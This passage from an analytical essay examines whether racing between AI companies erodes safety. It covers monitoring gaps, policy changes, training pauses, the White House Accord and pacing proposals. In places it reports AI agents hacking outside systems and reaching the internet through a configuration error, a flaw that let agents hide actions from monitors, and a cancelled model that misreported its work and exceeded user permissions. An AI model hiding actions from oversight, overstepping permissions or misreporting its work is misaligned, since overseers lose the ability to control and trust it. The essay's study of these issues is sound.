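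Calculations about nuclear reactions could also be badly wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. If there is even a one in a thousand chance that a calculation contains a mistake of this kind, a calculated risk of three in a million can't be relied on. AI developers don't yet have a theory from which to calculate the risk.

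### After Germany dropped out

Fear of a German bomb was the main reason the project began, and many of its scientists joined for the same reason. In 1942, Germany gave up trying to build a bomb in time for the war. For more than two years, the Americans raced against a rival that had largely stopped. They learned this only in late 1944, when an intelligence mission following the Allied armies found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

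The work didn't slow down when they found out. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test followed in July. By then the United States expected to use the bomb against Japan, which had no serious prospect of building its own. Ending the war sooner was a substantial reason to continue, but it wasn't what had justified the original hurry. They should also have recalculated the acceptable risk of an accident, since they could no longer lose a nuclear race.

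Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because Germany was no longer a competitor. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he described why colleagues with similar doubts had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their predictions were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some were afraid of damaging their careers.

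AI companies have all of these motives and a commercial one. The Manhattan Project was also a single programme that one government could have ordered to stop, whereas several American companies would still be racing one another to build advanced AI if China dropped out.

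## What AI companies have done to safety under competition

While competing for the lead in AI, OpenAI left some of its training runs unmonitored until the summer of 2026, and Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Later that year, both companies halted training despite the competition, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model. Competition may not explain the first two decisions, since a company with no rivals might still skimp on safety to save money or because it misjudged the danger. The later decisions may not have come from conscience either, because even a company that cared only about winning might slow down to avoid a scandal.

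Hill and Stein could compare biologists who were racing each other with publicly funded groups that had less reason to hurry. Every leading AI developer has rivals, so nobody can make the same comparison for AI. Researchers could still compare how one company behaves when a rival is close behind and when it isn't, or how two companies behave when they face the same rivals.

### Testing, monitoring and staff

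In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI had stronger competitors by 2025, so the reports fit the prediction that competition reduces safety testing. But OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also relied on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automated tests may take hours where experts need weeks, so testing could become shorter and still find the same faults.

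To separate these explanations, one would need to know how long testers had with each model and what rivals released around the same time. If testing periods shrank mainly when a rival was about to launch, automation would not explain the change well. OpenAI has promised to publish reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards with each new model, and it could include the testing dates in them.

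The gap in monitoring is better documented because OpenAI described it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used to focus its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

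OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers. The estimate is useful because few companies publish figures on how much safety measures require. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, so if that made up a third of a company's compute, monitoring would add about 7% to the company's total. The figure can't be used to test Gan's assumption that racing companies put 5% of their compute into safety research, because monitoring can catch a current model misbehaving without making the next one safer.

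A company in a close race has an obvious reason to save that compute for research. OpenAI's account suggests that it misjudged where the danger was. Both explanations may be true, since people under pressure find it easier to believe that a less demanding precaution is enough.

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (October 2026) reported that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found several vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's precautions were too weak, but the review does not show that a company without rivals would have had better ones.

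Anthropic has moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The company gave up the work those engineers would have done on products to sell. The transfers began three months before the July incidents, so the incidents can't have prompted them. But good security also keeps competitors from stealing a company's models, so a company that cared only about winning might have made the same move. The number of security staff is therefore a poor measure of how much a company will sacrifice for safety, and the number of staff who study alignment would be a better one.

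### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's main safety policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sets out what the company must do when a model becomes dangerously capable. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision.

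To use the provision, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's).

If every developer followed such a rule, none could be the first to lower its standards. But one careless developer without the rule would let all the others lower their standards towards its own. How much they could lower them depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, which works better for misuse than for accidents. If a rival's model already tells anyone who asks how to make a biological weapon, a second model that does the same adds fairly little danger. Accident risk accumulates more, because each poorly controlled system can fail by itself. If two systems each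 have an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%. A rival's recklessness is therefore a bad reason to relax precautions against accidents, even if it is sometimes a fair reason to relax those against misuse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also leaves room for commercial pressure to influence the company's leaders. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the leaders can reject its advice, with a board committee overseeing their decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. So far, the best-documented change since the provision appeared is that OpenAI tightened its requirements in August 2026, even though it was competing closely with Anthropic.

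Anthropic made a stricter promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, when it accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer quotes this commitment and reports that Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original pledge as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if adequate protections weren't ready before a model reached the next level of danger.

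Anthropic gave competition as a reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company argued that blindly following the old principle would not make the world safer while others pressed ahead. Karnofsky, who had warned in 2021 that people overrate competition, advocated the change. He thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

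Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July. It has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review, and an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic published four versions in the policy's first 29 months and five more between February and July 2026. Frequent revision may mean that the company is learning quickly, but it also means that outsiders can't rely on any particular wording to remain in place once it becomes hard for the company to follow.

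This is the clearest case of competition weakening safety at a major AI company, because the company itself cited its rivals. But competition weakened a promise, and a company can drop a promise without doing less safety work. Karnofsky's objection to specific commitments might also have led to the change even without competitors. If competition was the main reason, Anthropic should be willing to accept a limit that binds everyone. In September it did call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", although supporting a rule that doesn't exist yet requires little of a company.

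### Departures and dismissals

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought the argument about competition to a much wider public. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" and said he was leaving the industry.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making this decision by themselves.

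This is first-hand testimony that people inside the companies reason as models of racing assume. But Coxon described their beliefs and did not say how much more safety work they would do without rivals. People who resign in protest are also probably not typical of those who stay. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed, gave his estimate of the extinction risk in a reply to Coxon. He agreed about the danger but did not endorse the charge of irresponsibility.

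A month later, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

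Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. Competition could have played a part even if OpenAI's account is right, because a company in a race has more secrets to protect. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Strict secrecy rules make such joint work risky for the people who do it. It would help to know whether OpenAI also fires staff who share similar information for commercial purposes.

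The three researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal have already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If so, this could harm safety more than the loss of the three researchers, and the harm would be hard to measure because it would come from concerns that employees didn't raise.

OpenAI's leaders may have ignored earlier warnings too. Basu cites a New York Times investigation from 29 September which found that executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives at a large company hear many warnings, and some turn out to be wrong. The racing explanation would be much stronger if internal messages showed that they dismissed these concerns because acting on them would have delayed the company's work.

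### Halted training and a cancelled release

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down somewhat in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow work on its Astra model and delay any release until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities.

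OpenAI had evidence that Astra might have reached "Critical", the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company told Fortune (2026) that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part.

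Anthropic at first seemed to take the opposite view. In mid-August it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own July incidents.

OpenAI halted training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the halt at 11 days.

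During that halt, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking users for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

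| Announced in 2026 | What the company gave up | Its stated reason | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slowed work on Astra | The model might have critical hacking abilities | Fear of liability or of new laws |
| 18 August | OpenAI lost two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | Security and monitoring had to catch up | Political pressure after the break-in |
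| Around 1 September | Anthropic lost several weeks of training on unreleased models | Its models had attacked real systems | OpenAI had just announced a pause |
| Late September | OpenAI lost 11 days of training on its most advanced models | A model had reached the internet | Fear of another public incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was less honest and exceeded its permissions | It would have been an unreliable product |

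These decisions count against the bleakest prediction, that companies in a close race will take no safety measures that slow them down. They also support the view that carelessness can cause delays. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It might have avoided some of the disruption by doing more of that work earlier.

OpenAI still gave up little by slowing down. Its two halts totalled 25 days, and neither stopped all of its research. By the middle of September it had released GPT-6 Astra, less than six weeks after announcing the slowdown. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note concerns that the new model was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

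Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra didn't necessarily slow OpenAI's progress, because the company turned to later models it expected to be more capable. Jain had said that the cancelled model was more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A day after the news broke, the company presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

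Some of the caution may have been good business, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that could exceed a trillion dollars, and another break-in might have frightened investors. Altman then said he would delay OpenAI's sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", while it reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its sale, and its leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf (2026) concludes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he isn't worried enough to postpone the sale.

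Politics may have mattered too. TechSpot wondered how far a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI's August slowdown, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due at the White House. The timing is suggestive at best, and OpenAI's framework had already required safeguards for a model like Astra before Sanders said anything in August.

The August slowdown is better evidence of a willingness to sacrifice speed than the cancelled release is. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back the cancelled model, because users would soon have noticed that it misreported its work and ignored the limits they set. By contrast, many customers would pay for exceptional hacking ability.

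The two companies' summer pauses also probably overlapped, and a company loses little ground by pausing while its main rival does the same. A months-long pause over a fault that no customer could detect, with no recent scandal and a rival about to launch, would be more revealing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

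OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has given a reason for limiting such pauses that is unrelated to beating another company. He writes that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, including rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also says that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. His argument justifies speed only if the defensive models are themselves aligned, and the models OpenAI tested in summer 2026 often weren't.

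### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The document is two pages long, including a page for signatures.

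The Accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
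- **An internal checking team** makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls independently.
- **A committee of independent board members** receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but for now it creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord also sets no limit on speed, which is why Gan expects it not to slow the race.

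An agreement like this could still reduce the pressure to cut back on safety. If all six companies pay for audits, none of them falls behind the others by doing so. But each has to believe that the others' audits are serious, which is hard when nobody has to publish the results. A company that suspects its rivals of buying cheap audits has a reason to do the same. No Chinese developer signed, so the agreement gives no reassurance to a company worried mainly about China.

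Karpf doubts that outside monitors can do much without government backing. Less than two weeks before the signing, he criticised Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. He argued that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there, whereas invited evaluators are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. They would also work beside people who earn far more, and might hope to be hired by the company they are evaluating.

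His objection applies equally to the Accord's auditors, but it is slightly overstated. METR and Redwood found serious flaws at OpenAI as invited guests, though they could not make the company fix them or check for themselves that it had.

Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Judging who is closer to the truth requires separating what the companies do because of the Accord from what they were already doing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both brought in METR before they signed, so their next outside reviews will be little evidence of the Accord's effect. A first independent audit at another signatory would be better evidence, especially if the auditor objected to a release and the company delayed it while a competitor went ahead.

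## Whether a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of racing have a strong reply to the accident objection. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, the world is safer if the winner makes fewer mistakes than its rivals, and a winner with time to spare can use it for safety work. The danger of accidents then becomes a reason to race. But this holds only if racing adds less danger than the leader's care removes, and a leader that is no more careful than its rivals makes nobody safer unless it slows down at some point.

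### The careful leader in numbers

Suppose the careful side's AI would cause an accident 15% of the time and the careless side's 35%. If the careful side has a 60% chance of winning, the overall accident risk is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 35%, or 23%. If racing raises the careful side's chance of winning to 90%, the risk falls to 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 35%, or 17%. Even someone who didn't otherwise care which side won would then want the careful side to race.

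Racing reduces the risk by the increase in the careful side's chance of winning times the difference between the two sides' risks, which here is 0.3 × 20, or 6 percentage points. That reduction disappears if racing makes both sides hurry and adds 6 points to each side's risk. If the careful side's AI failed 30% of the time instead of 15%, the reduction would be only 1.5 points. If the rival sped up as well and the careful side's chance of winning stayed at 60%, there would be no reduction.

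Someone who also fears rule by the rival can accept a larger increase in risk. The table compares this example with one in which both sides have the same 23% risk.

| Enmity (e) | Most that racing can add to both risks if the racer is more careful | Most it can add if both sides are equally careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 points | 0 points |
| 0.5 | about 17 points | about 12 points |
| 1 | about 28 points | about 26 points |

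The racer's extra care matters most at e = 0, where it is the only reason to race. At e = 1, that care barely changes the limit, because fear of the rival already justifies most of the risk.

A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used this argument to explain why Anthropic doesn't stop. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds AI quickly and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. With three equally matched companies, Anthropic's participation would raise the overall chance from 60% to about 67%. But a third competitor also makes the race closer. If that pressure lowered every company's chance of success by more than 7 points, Anthropic would do more good by leaving.

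Little evidence shows how much the sides differ in care. The best-documented accidents of 2026 happened at American companies, but this may only be because those companies had the most capable agents and disclosed more. Each side may also race because it believes it is the careful one, which Tan calls the saviour's trap.

### Why Amodei wants a slower pace

Even a leader that is no more careful than its rivals could reduce the risk by using the time its lead gives it to work on safety. Amodei's two essays on pacing, from September and November 2026, contain the most detailed plan for doing so by someone who runs a leading AI company.

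In January Amodei had called substantially slowing AI untenable. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also thinks extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when the question about a proposed pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He writes that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment.

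His September plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.
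- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators are partly meant to make the other steps possible, because a company is more likely to slow down if evaluators inside its rivals can confirm that those companies have slowed down too.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and of AI progress in general. The government could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it.

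The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of later models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and the successor builds another, without any human involvement or understanding. The wait would give people a chance to find a model's faults before a company uses it to help design the next one.

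He still rejects a halt, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also expects great benefits from AI and thinks it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### How much delay the measures bring

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety researchers can still use it, which gives them a small head start.

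Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

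The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how long such measures would delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimates, which the group considers highly uncertain.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
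| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The group assumed that companies would apply these rules throughout the period of rapid progress. In the second case, it also assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements. A law with exceptions would delay AI less.

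The six-week delay in pretraining has a far smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company can start its training run later with better methods. Amodei could still be right that six weeks is a substantial commercial sacrifice, since a company can give up much of its lead over a competitor without delaying dangerous capabilities by much.

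Anthropic may also have given up less than it seems. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders would need to see the original schedule to know, and embedded evaluators could check it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Häggström (2026) calculates that the 14-day wait, repeated for each new generation of Claude, would add 84 days if six more generations separated the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return. That is about three times the AI Futures Project's longer estimate of four weeks, because Häggström assumes all progress stops during each wait. He finds even 84 days absurdly inadequate, and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors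 do the same.

In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public might then get each model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. The rule would also slow companies most when AI was improving fastest, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to slow companies only a little.

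Another of the group's proposals would make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety work because regulators can't easily tell it apart from capability research. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would have to share the results with its competitors. But a fixed share causes most of its delay early on, when AI is less dangerous and also less useful for safety research.

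*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a firm cap on the computing power a company may use for research, along with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for those that grow gradually. A separate limit on the size of each training run would make the cap harder to evade.

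The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, complains that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies, and warns against deciding lightly to slow AI down, given the benefits of more advanced systems. It supports preparing for a possible slowdown, because the direct risks could be serious and a public backlash might otherwise produce worse rules. The complaint about vagueness is fair, since a 14-day wait and a 5% limit on capability research both count as pacing but would have very different effects on safety and on the race with China.

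### The race to the top

Amodei also argues that Anthropic's lead makes other companies safer. In his "race to the top", a leading company shows that a safety practice is workable, and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

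He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His argument differs from the one in the 15% and 35% example because Anthropic doesn't have to win to reduce the risk, as long as whoever wins has copied its precautions. In that example, if the careful side's chance of winning stayed at 60%, lowering the careless side's risk from 35% to 20% would bring the overall risk down from 23% to 17%. To get the same reduction by racing, the careful side would have to raise its chance of winning to 90%.

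Amodei admits a tension in this plan. A leading company has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz treats that admission as a serious problem for Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's racing leads its competitors to copy some of its safety practices, but also to hurry towards superintelligence. In his view, the safety benefits don't justify the faster race if those practices are inadequate, as he believes they are, and if a company in second place could spread them almost as well. He also complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practices and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

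The recruitment story is only weak evidence that competitors adopt burdensome precautions. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which could mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. Even if applicants do care about safety, their interest is more likely to spread visible practices than months of extra alignment work. The events of August 2026 fit Mowshowitz's point about second place. OpenAI announced a slowdown first and Anthropic disclosed its own pause a few weeks later, so neither company needed to be the clear leader to put pressure on the other.

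### A leader that speeds up

A lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time for it. Anthropic has paused training and delayed a model, but it has also been working much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

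A company that works twice as fast but stops all work for six weeks each year still makes almost 1.8 times as much progress as before. Anthropic's six-week delay affected only pretraining, so it probably slowed the company less than a full stop would have. Amodei can reply that he would slow down further if every American company had to, and that he wants such a rule because progress is so fast. But until that rule exists, Anthropic's own progress is making the problem more urgent.

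METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible precaution for a company that wants to keep its lead for safety, but a company that only wanted to win would do the same. The redactions make it harder for outsiders to tell which kind of company Anthropic is.

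### How long the American lead is

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. American companies can use their lead over China for safety work only if they all slow down, so the second step of Amodei's plan matters more than anything Anthropic does alone.

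Even the larger lead is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and a country that refuses to be overtaken can't delay its progress by more than its lead. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and China always works at full speed. If the United States stops, China catches up after nine months. If the United States works at half speed, China catches up after 18 months. In both cases, when China catches up, the United States is nine months behind where it would have been at full speed.

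Slowing down in the United States uses up less of the American lead if it also slows China. Chinese companies can improve their models by distillation, which means training them on the answers of a better model, or by stealing methods and finished models. The AI Futures Project expects these companies to progress more slowly if the American AI they can copy is less advanced.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Time until China catches up | Delay gained |
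|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 9 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 100% | 18 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 75% | 36 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 58% | about 9 years | about 4.7 years |

These figures assume steady progress, which recursive self-improvement would upset. On that assumption, Amodei's plan would gain the year or two he wants if China slowed by about a quarter. Tighter export controls, better security and less distillation might conceivably slow it that much.

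The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two would not be enough. Lifland writes that "many years" of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, even if AI helps with the safety research. In July the group had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay of almost five years requires China to slow nearly as much as the United States does (see the last row of the table). Lifland therefore concludes that safety probably depends on an international agreement. He would pause AI research immediately, try to negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. In that case, he thinks American companies should go as slowly as they can without losing.

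Lifland and Amodei agree about what to do if an agreement proves impossible, and disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. The American lead is valuable if a year of extra work would lower the risk from 40% to 10%, but if the risk would fall only to 38%, the United States could use its entire lead and still face almost the same danger. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and a company that has never aligned a superintelligence has little basis for setting a deadline for doing so.

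### Computing power as a different kind of lead

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks that measuring the lead in months makes pacing look more damaging than it is. Pacing here means running research on advanced AI below full speed while continuing to put existing AI to work. He accepts the safety case for it and argues that the United States can do it without endangering its security, because the country's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power.

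More computing power allows more experiments and more AI researchers, but research speeds up by less than the increase in compute because not all of it can happen in parallel. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. This is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same pattern holds, a company that used only twice its counterpart's compute for research would still work about 1.4 times as fast and have over 40% of its compute left for safety and security.

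Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also found a large gap in compute spending, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. That ratio is higher than Parrack's, probably because MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups rather than China's largest technology companies.

Compute also runs AI workers, and a country's number of them depends on its chips rather than on who has the best model. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for other uses. If three American companies each matched China's entire research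 effort, the figure would still be 15.

Parrack's version of pacing is a good answer to part of Leavy's complaint that pacing helps China. Leavy calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage" and worries that developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese AI, which gives Beijing leverage over them. Parrack's version would let American companies keep selling to those countries, with more compute to serve them. It does less to answer Leavy's complaint about open-weight models, although American companies could still release older ones while pacing their most advanced.

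American companies' advantage in compute has probably given them less of a lead than Parrack's figure of 1.9 suggests, because following is easier than leading and Chinese companies can copy. If American companies really did research almost twice as fast, their lead should have been growing by many months each year, yet Amodei says it is rarely more than 6–12 months. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI takes over more of the research. This is plausible, but a government can't use it to judge how far it can slow down today.

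He considers three ways in which the advantage might fail:

- **China might pool its compute while American companies compete.** If the best Chinese company had a fifth of China's compute, an American rival with 3.5 times as much would have only 70% of what China could assemble. Parrack's other figures suggest the American companies are larger than this, since he thinks each could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own.
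- **Export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly.** If the American company's advantage fell from 3.5 times to 1.5 times, its advantage in research speed would fall from about 1.9 to 1.2. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place for this reason, and Mowshowitz, who agrees that the country can afford reasonable precautions, supports three bills to tighten them.
- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** A country that was three months behind but worked 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months. That is reassuring if nothing decisive happens in those months. It is no help if the country in front has AI that can improve itself rapidly.

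The last case again raises the question of whether a short lead can be decisive. Parrack's argument is most convincing to someone who expects AI to change the balance of power through years of deployment. Anyone who thinks this will happen within weeks of a breakthrough will care more about a lead of a few months than about the chips.

### What theft does to the lead

A rival can erase a lead of months at once by stealing the leader's models. Parrack calls the American advantage "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal them or copy the methods behind them, and he doesn't think the companies are on course to stop a determined state from doing so.

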